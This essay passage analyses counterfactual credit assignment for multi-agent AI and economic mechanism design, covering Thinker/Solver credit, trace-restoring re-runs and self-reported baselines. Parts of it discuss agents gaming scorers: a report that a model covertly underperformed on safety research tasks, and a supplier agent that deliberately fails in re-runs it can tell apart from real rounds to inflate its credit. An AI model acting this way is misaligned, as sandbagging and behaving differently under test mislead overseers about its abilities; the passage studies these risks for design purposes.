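Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization, the method described earlier for training a Thinker and a Solver on mathematics problems, measures the baseline by having the Solver attempt each problem again without the Thinker's reasoning. The method, which Li and colleagues introduced in March 2026, credits the Thinker with the difference in score. The credit is negative if the reasoning misled a Solver that would have been right alone. The training algorithm then rescales the credits and uses them to adjust the Thinker.

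Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the score of the Solver's second answer does not change the average direction of the Thinker's learning, provided that answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote for the first. The researchers can ensure this because they control what the Solver reads. Unlike a supplier that might drive off its substitute, the Thinker has no way to drive off the Solver before the test.

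The Solver needs a different rule because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score. Its reward combines the team's score with the score it gets working alone.

Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker after training. Accuracy fell from 61% to 56.4% for one model, from 53.4% to 52% for another, and from 77.6% to 76% for a third. The lower figures directly measure a no-promiser baseline, and they show that the Solver could reach most of the original accuracy alone.

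The evidence for the training method itself is less consistent. With a different training algorithm, the method beat the shared reward by 1.4 points for one model and trailed it by 2.6 for another, and each figure comes from a single run. Li and colleagues leave adversarial collaborators to future work, so the results don't show how well the method would work if a Thinker tried to inflate its credit.

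### Going back to the recorded moment

Chen, Sun and colleagues object in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) that removing an agent changes the conditions under which the next one works. The Solver normally reads a problem and a plan. If the scorer deletes the plan and prompts the Solver again, the Solver reads something it would rarely or never see in an ordinary run, and may behave differently for that reason. More runs don't help, because they all have the same flaw.

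To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in a three-agent team working on 150 mathematics problems. They focused on 52 problems where the message had an above-average influence on the final answer and different messages led to different success rates. Deleting the message changed the success rate by 20 percentage points on a typical problem, but the rises and falls mostly cancelled out, so the average change was only 2 points. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise.

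They call this difference a bias because they want to know what a message was worth compared with others the same agent might have written. A team without the agent is the right comparison for finding out whether the agent was needed at all. So the objection is strongest when a scorer removes an agent to judge one of its choices. It is weaker against a no-promiser baseline, as long as the remaining agents get instructions that suit a smaller team.

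Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, keeps the agent and changes only its message. The system records everything the agents read and write. The scorer restores the team to the moment before a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the job several times from each. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. If four messages have average rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first message's credit is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and the last message's credit is 0 − 0.67 = −0.67.

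With four runs from each message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 fresh runs. Two separate sets of 16 runs agreed only slightly better, at 0.73. A model trained to predict each message's value without any runs reached 0.29. A two-agent team that Chen and colleagues trained with C3 scored 82.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit. In another setting, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than a method that relies on predicted values, because C3 regenerates only what comes after the message.

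Small effects are still hard to measure. In a two-agent team, rankings from two halves of the same set of runs had a correlation of 0.64. For the first message in a chain of ten agents, the correlation was 0.01, mainly because that message made little difference to the result.

A scorer could use the same approach to measure a software supplier's default. The scorer would return the supplier to the moment before it promised, block the promise, and run the supplier 100 times from there. If the supplier delivered in 70 of those runs, its credit for that promise would be 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, with a standard error of about 0.3. Neither a control group nor random refusal can measure the credit for a single promise this precisely.

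This works only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next, or if the scorer can redraw any random parts with the right probabilities. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when the record omits something relevant, such as the state of the outside world, which restoring the text does not reset. The results of their mathematics teams depend on little besides the teams' messages, but a delivery also depends on traffic, stock and what other customers have ordered.

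### Which default to run

If a promise, or any other action, is blocked, we still have to decide what the agent does instead. Li, Lee and Bareinboim make this an explicit choice in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (July 2026). They use the Shapley value to divide the credit for an outcome among a single agent's successive actions. To measure what a set of actions contributed, they replace those actions with ones from a *base policy* and run the rest again. Where the new run matches the old one, they keep the original luck, so that it isn't mistaken for skill.

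The base policy can be random, a fixed reference, or the agent's own policy. Li, Lee and Bareinboim use the agent's own policy in training, so an action earns credit for being better than what the agent usually does.

They show how much this choice matters with a small puzzle, in which an agent takes 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline is random behavior, the steps get fairly even credit, with a little less after the door opens. They then measure the same 13 steps against a base policy that always heads for the goal but ignores walls. The steps after the door now get almost no credit, because the base policy would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to collecting the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the base policy would have got wrong.

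In one of their training tests, an agent had to learn to prefer a reward that depended on its skill to one that depended on luck. Several older methods did as well as the new one or better when the rewards had no noise, but the new method succeeded more often than all of them when noise was added. In a second test, which included tempting shortcuts, only the new method kept working on tasks much longer than ten steps. It needed many extra simulated runs to do this, and a replay method that favoured important stretches of past attempts.

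If the baseline for a promise is the agent's own policy, the agent again has an incentive to have a bad default. Suppose two agents each write a message that leads to a reward of 1. If one usually earns 0.8 and the other usually earns 0.2, the first gets a credit of 0.2 and the second gets 0.8. This may be harmless in training, where the aim is to improve each agent, but it would be a poor way to choose between them.

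A fixed reference removes that incentive. If the scorer assumes that a typical supplier delivers half the time without a promise, every kept promise earns 0.5 × 6 = 3, and no supplier can gain by becoming less dependable. But a supplier that was certain to deliver even without a promise also earns 3. An earlier copy of the agent, saved before anyone scored it, might be a good compromise, since it would reflect the agent's own habits and the agent could not change the copy afterwards.

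### A default that the promiser still produces

Re-running is most convincing when it measures what others would have done. If the substitute is also software, the scorer can run it without the supplier and see that it brings something worth 4, whatever the supplier says. The scorer would miss only what the supplier did before the recorded moment, such as persuading the substitute to leave.

The supplier's own default is different because the supplier produces it during the test. If it knows that a run without a promise will set its baseline, it can choose not to deliver. A penalty for misreporting may not apply, since the supplier has reported nothing.

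A supplier can also lose less by spoiling a re-run than by spoiling a real round. It loses *c* for each real unit it withholds, but may lose nothing by failing in a simulation. If it can tell the two apart, it can keep making unpromised deliveries in real rounds and make none in re-runs, which raises its credit from 1.8 to 6. Otherwise, it has to give up real deliveries too. The scorer therefore needs to make re-runs look like ordinary rounds, which will be difficult if the supplier can check its surroundings.

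In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. The study did not look at baselines. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who says there is no evidence that the model was being strategic. But an agent can distort its baseline without a strategy if it works less well in the runs that the scorer uses for comparison.

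None of these experiments scored agents' promises against what those agents do by default. The closest is *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), in which two agents each choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which option is unsafe, by giving up a small reward of its own, and it can then post a warning.

Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, replays the game with the agent paying for the information and with each valid alternative. Paying earns credit only if it beats the best alternative, whatever the hidden facts turn out to be, so the agent can't earn more by habitually choosing a bad alternative. This works because no alternative reveals the same information. But a supplier could always make the delivery without promising it, so its best alternative would be worth 10 and a kept promise would earn nothing for the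 delivery itself.

Malenfant's results also suggest that models would respond differently to a baseline. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol never paid for the information when its share of the team's reward was slightly too small to cover the cost, and always paid when it was slightly more than enough. A model that follows its payoffs this closely might well lower its default if that earned it credit. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying was against its own interest, even though it understood the payoffs.

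In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could have software suppliers promise some deliveries and make others without a promise, and tell only half of the suppliers that their unpromised deliveries set the baseline. If that half then made fewer unpromised deliveries than the other half, the difference would show how much the scoring had lowered their baseline.

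## Scoring rules that make an honest baseline worth reporting

A promiser that knows a test will set its baseline can behave differently during the test. A scorer could instead ask the promiser for its baseline and assign credit so that an honest answer earns the most. Economists have known how to do this for some kinds of private information since the early 1970s, when Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised an auction that William Vickrey described in 1961.

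### Payments that an agent cannot move

In Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The same idea works for someone buying a service. Suppose a promisee wants a delivery worth 10 that would cost one supplier 3 and a rival 6. Each states the lowest price it would accept, and the promisee hires the cheaper one at the price the other stated.

The supplier is paid 6 whether it states 3 or 5. If it states 7, it loses a job that would have brought a profit of 3. A supplier whose cost was 7 could win the job by stating 5, but it would then make a loss of 1. The stated price affects who gets the job but not what the winner is paid, so each supplier does best to state its real cost.

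Groves and Clarke's payments extend this to other joint decisions. Each agent receives the value that everyone else gets with its help, minus the most they could have got without that agent. The promisee gets 10 with the supplier and would have kept 4 after paying the rival 6, so the supplier receives 10 − 4 = 6. This equals its no-act credit in the earlier example, where the substitute was worth 4.

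*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and machine learning, shows that these payments and difference rewards use the same formula. Both depend on subtracting a term the agent cannot change.

The payments therefore share the weaknesses of difference rewards. They can add up to more than the value produced, and someone then has to fund the excess.

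Groves and Clarke's guarantee also covers only what agents report, so the supplier can still raise its payment from 6 to 10 by paying its rival to leave the market.

A no-promise baseline breaks the rule even without a rival, because it depends on the supplier's own behavior. The supplier can lower the subtracted term from 8.2 to 4 by stopping its unpromised deliveries. Fixing the default at some number would restore the guarantee, but the credit would no longer measure what this supplier added.

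Language models may raise a further problem because their preferences can depend on the prompt, whereas Groves and Clarke assume that each agent has one set of preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that some assignment of prompts will therefore always make a false report strictly better than an honest one. This doesn't show how often such prompts would occur in practice. Keeping the same prompt from the report to the payment would presumably help.

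### Stating a baseline and being held to it

A scorer can discourage false statements by sometimes requiring the promiser to act as stated. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* applies this method to electricity customers, who gain by overstating their normal consumption.

Each household states how much it plans to use in the peak hours. The company then picks some households at random and asks them to cut back. It pays these households for every unit they use below their stated figure, and charges the other households for every unit they use below theirs. A household that overstates its baseline therefore gains if the company asks it to cut back and loses if the company doesn't.

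Write *r* for the reward per unit and *e* for the price of electricity. The main theorem for this simple version has three conditions:

- The reward is at least the highest value any household places on a unit, minus *e*.
- The penalty per unit is at least *e*.
- The chance of a call is at most *e*/(*r* + *e*).

Every household then does best by stating its real baseline. The households the company calls give up all their flexible consumption, and the rest use what they would have used anyway, so nobody pays a penalty.

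In the paper's example, electricity costs $0.15 per unit and no household values a unit at more than $1.30. The lowest suitable reward is $1.15, and the company can call each household at most 0.15/1.30, or 11.5%, of the time. With a 10% chance of a call, overstating by one unit gains 0.1 × 115 = 11.5 cents on average and loses 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 cents. With a 20% chance, it gains 23 cents and loses 12, so the household does best by stating the highest figure the company will accept.

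Random selection is expensive because most of the recruited households are idle during any given event. To save 100 kilowatt-hours from households that can each give up 5, the company needs 20 households at a time but must recruit about 174. The average cost is $1.51 per kilowatt-hour saved, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for programmes of this type.

Much of that gap exists because the company pays everyone enough to persuade the most reluctant household. In a fuller version, households also state how much they value electricity, and each household's reward depends on what the others state, much as in Vickrey's auction. This lowers the cost to $0.84.

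The paper compares this with the California method described earlier, under which every household would inflate its baseline by the full 20% that the rules allow. Self-reporting would remove the gain from inflating it. The comparison is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that customers know exactly how much they would use. It also ignores any attempt by households to distort their use on the ten earlier days in the California baseline, which could make that method look even worse.

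Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, allow consumption to vary unpredictably, for instance with the weather. They charge households for the square of the gap, in either direction, between the consumption they state and what they actually use. Households still overstate slightly. In one example with a 10% chance of being called on to cut consumption, the overstatement is 0.0011 kilowatt-hours, whereas the paper's formula for a California-style method gives at least 0.005.

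Wang and Tang object that having to report a baseline may put customers off, and that models of this kind are too simple for real programmes. Muthirayan and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that peak events are rare and that household energy software could do the reporting. Their answer seems plausible for electricity, and reporting seems even easier for software agents that already announce what they will do.

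### Checking the statements against each other

A promiser may know in advance the odds of what it would do, without knowing what it would do on a particular day. Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2022), in *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets*, deal with this by asking customers first for the probabilities of different baselines and costs, and then, each day, which of these has occurred. A payment like Groves and Clarke's rewards customers for reporting the probabilities honestly, and a penalty applies if their daily reports don't match those probabilities over time.

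A supplier might say that it would make 70% of its deliveries even without promising them. Before each round, it would then say whether it would make that delivery without a promise. Answering "no" would earn it more credit, so it would be tempted to do so too often. To discourage this, the scorer would fine it if its share of "no" answers strayed too far from 30%.

An honest supplier's answers will also stray by chance, so the scorer must allow a margin. Satchidanandan and colleagues' formula requires a margin of at least 16 percentage points after 100 rounds and about 2 points after 10,000. The fine must also eventually grow faster than the number of rounds. Their guarantee applies to average payoffs over an unlimited number of days, so it offers little protection against a supplier that makes a few dozen promises and leaves.

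The scoring rules also assume that customers cannot change the odds. A supplier that really stopped making most of its unpromised deliveries could truthfully report a default delivery rate of 20% and pass every check.

### The best understatement

Random calling is easier to apply to promises than this two-stage method. The supplier offers a promise and states the average value the promisee would get without it. The promisee accepts with probability *p* (here *p* is not the supplier's default). If the promisee accepts and the supplier keeps the promise, the supplier earns credit for the value above its stated baseline. If the promisee declines, the scorer compares the stated baseline with what the promisee then gets. The earlier random refusals only measured the default, but these also give the supplier a reason not to lie.

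Suppose a unit of credit is worth *w*, and the scorer charges *k* times the square of any understatement *x*. A supplier that always keeps its promises gains, on average,

*pwx* − (1 − *p*)*kx*².

The gain grows in proportion to the lie, while the penalty grows with its square. The best lie is the one at which a little more would add as much penalty as credit, so that *pw* = 2(1 − *p*)*kx*, or

*x* = *pw* / (2*k*(1 − *p*)).

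When *w* and *k* are both 1, the supplier understates its baseline by 0.5 if the promisee accepts half the promises, and by about 0.06 if the promisee accepts a tenth of them. The supplier always understates it at least slightly, because a very small lie carries almost no penalty.

The promisee pays for this honesty by declining useful promises. In the delivery example, the honest baseline is 8.2, so each refusal loses 1.8 on average:

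| Chance of acceptance | Best understatement | Credit for a kept promise | Value lost to refusals per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.86 | 162 |

Electricity companies avoid most of this loss by recruiting more households than they need. This doesn't work for a promisee who has ten suppliers offering the same delivery and needs only one. Once one supplier has promised, the other nine have little reason to deliver, so declining their offers doesn't show whether they would have delivered if no one had promised.

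A heavier penalty can replace some of the refusals. If the promisee accepts 80% of promises, raising *k* from 1 to 36 reduces the best understatement from 2 to 0.06. But a penalty also falls on honest suppliers who are unlucky. A promisee who declines gets either 10 or 4, so an honest statement of 8.2 is always wrong by 1.8 or 4.2, and the squared gap averages 7.56. With *p* at 0.1 and *k* at 1, an honest supplier would expect 0.18 in credit and 6.8 in penalties from each offer, so it would do better to promise nothing.

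Muthirayan and colleagues face the same problem with households and solve it by not penalizing small gaps. To do the same for this delivery, the scorer would have to ignore gaps of up to 4.2. The supplier could then state a baseline of 5.8 without risking a penalty and raise its credit from 1.8 to 4.2.

Averaging works better here because good and bad luck mostly cancel out when the scorer compares the statement with the average result of many refusals. The honest supplier breaks even when each average covers about 38 refusals, whether *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 1 or *p* is 0.8 and *k* is 36. It reaches 38 refusals after about 42 offers in the first case and 190 in the second. So this method suits suppliers that often make the same kind of promise, but not a government with one climate pledge.

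### Making the false statement true

The supplier can also avoid the penalty by changing its behavior to match what it said. In *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, a household that has overstated its baseline can use the extra electricity, which costs 15 cents a unit. Raising the penalty above 15 cents therefore doesn't discourage overstatement any further, because the household would use the electricity instead of paying the penalty.

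Muthirayan and colleagues separate the two responses. In the notation for promises, their formula for the total overstatement is

(*d* + *λ*) × *pw* / (1 − *p*).

The scorer controls *λ*, which equals 1/(2*k*) here and shrinks as the penalty rises. The *λ* part is the false statement, and it matches the formula above. The other part is a real change in behavior. Its size depends on *d*, which the scorer cannot change. *d* is larger when the household loses less by using more than it wants.

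Suppose the supplier loses *y*² each time the promisee declines if it has really lowered its default by *y*, so *d* is 0.5. With *p* at 0.5 and *w* and *k* at 1, the supplier lowers its real default by 0.5 and then understates the lowered default by another 0.5, so its stated baseline falls from 8.2 to 7.2. If the scorer makes the penalty ten times heavier, the understatement shrinks to 0.05, but the supplier still lowers its real default by 0.5, and the promisee loses that amount on average whenever they decline.

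Accepting fewer promises reduces both. With *p* at 0.1 and the original penalty, each falls to about 0.06. Some real lowering remains because the first small reduction costs the supplier almost nothing. If every withheld unit cost the same amount *c*, as in the earlier examples, the supplier would withhold nothing once *pw*/(1 − *p*) was below *c*. Real suppliers probably have at least a few unpromised deliveries they barely care about and would drop first.

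### Benchmarks, peers, caps and discounts

A scorer can also stop asking promisers for their defaults, or make the answers matter less. The next table compares several ways of doing this for three suppliers that would make 100%, 70% and 20% of their deliveries without a promise. The last two columns show how much extra credit per kept promise the 70% supplier could earn from each of two ways of manipulating its baseline.

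| Rule | 100% supplier | 70% supplier | 20% supplier | Gain from stopping unpromised deliveries | Gain from driving off the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Fixed benchmark of 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline from peers that deliver 70% of the time | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | Up to 1.2 |
| Difference, up to a cap of 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
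| Half the difference | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Value minus half the baseline | 5 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

**Fixed benchmarks.** Schneider found that chemical plants made more of the waste gas HFC-23 when they could earn credits for destroying it, and then proposed an ambitious benchmark for the gas. Suppose the benchmark allowed 1 tonne of waste for every 100 tonnes of coolant. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of coolant and burned all its waste would earn credit for 100 tonnes, whether it had made 200 tonnes of waste or 300. It would gain nothing by making more waste or by lying about its past.

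A plant could still earn more by making more coolant, unless the scheme limited that too. This is a real concern because Schneider also found that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much coolant the plants made.

A benchmark gives the wrong credit to every plant whose own baseline differs from it. A plant that would have made only 80 tonnes of waste gets credit for 20 tonnes it would never have made, while one that would have released 250 gets credit for only 100. An ambitious benchmark reduces the first error but increases the second, so some useful promises are never made. The 20% supplier in the table adds 4.8 by promising but earns only 0.6, so it won't promise if keeping the promise costs it 1.

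A baseline taken from similar agents adjusts to events that a fixed benchmark misses, such as a flood that delays everyone's deliveries. A supplier cannot lower this baseline by lying or by becoming less dependable. But the supplier can still gain by driving away a substitute that its peers' customers also use, and a small group of peers could agree to perform badly together.

Muthirayan and colleagues also point out that customers can manipulate even a baseline based on other customers' consumption, because electricity companies usually adjust it for the customer's own recent consumption. If the other customers average 5 units and the customer uses 20% more than usual the day before an event, the baseline rises to 6.

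Without a correction, a peer baseline overpays suppliers that are more dependable than their peers and underpays those that are less dependable. The most dependable suppliers therefore have the most to gain from joining the scheme.

A cap limits the gain from every kind of manipulation but doesn't remove it. The 70% supplier can reach the cap of 3 by driving off its substitute or by stopping its unpromised deliveries. Once it has done one, it has no reason to do the other. Without a cap, doing both would raise its credit to 10.

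The California calculation suggests that promisers will claim as much as a cap allows when manipulation is easy. If everyone did so, the scorer could correct for it by reducing every claim, but this would penalize anyone who had been honest. A cap also gives too little credit to the promisers that add most, such as the 20% supplier. They might split one valuable promise into several smaller ones, each with its own cap.

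The simplest discount credits only a fraction of the measured difference. According to Calel's comment on Schneider's article, Schneider wanted the HFC-23 scheme to credit only a proportion of the reductions. Crediting half the difference halves the gain from lying, lowering the default or driving off a substitute. It also halves the reward for useful promises, so a supplier might skip a repair worth 5 because it would earn only 2.5. Calel argues that the scheme's bad incentives came from a more fundamental institutional failure, in which case smaller credits would reduce the damage without removing its cause.

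Another kind of discount subtracts only a fraction *t* of the baseline:

credit = value − *t* × baseline.

When *t* is 1, this is ordinary counterfactual credit. When *t* is 0, a kept promise earns its full value, regardless of what would have happened without it. For values between 0 and 1, a dependable supplier keeps some credit for its reliability and gains less by manipulating its baseline than it would at *t* = 1. The most profitable understatement of the baseline shrinks to *t* times its size at *t* = 1.

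But a low *t* encourages easy promises again. The supplier in the earlier example could promise either a delivery worth 10 that it was certain to make anyway, or a repair worth 5 that it would otherwise skip. It earns 10 − 10*t* for the delivery and 5 for the repair, so it prefers the repair only if *t* is above 0.5. At *t* = 0.6, the 70% supplier would still gain about 2.5 per kept promise by stopping its unpromised deliveries.

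A scorer could instead choose *t* to match what the assurance is worth. In the earlier example, a believable promise of certain delivery saved the promisee 1 in preparations. Setting *t* at 0.9 gives the supplier 1 for that promise. But it leaves 90% of the original incentive to lower the baseline, so the scorer would still need random refusals or some other check on the default.
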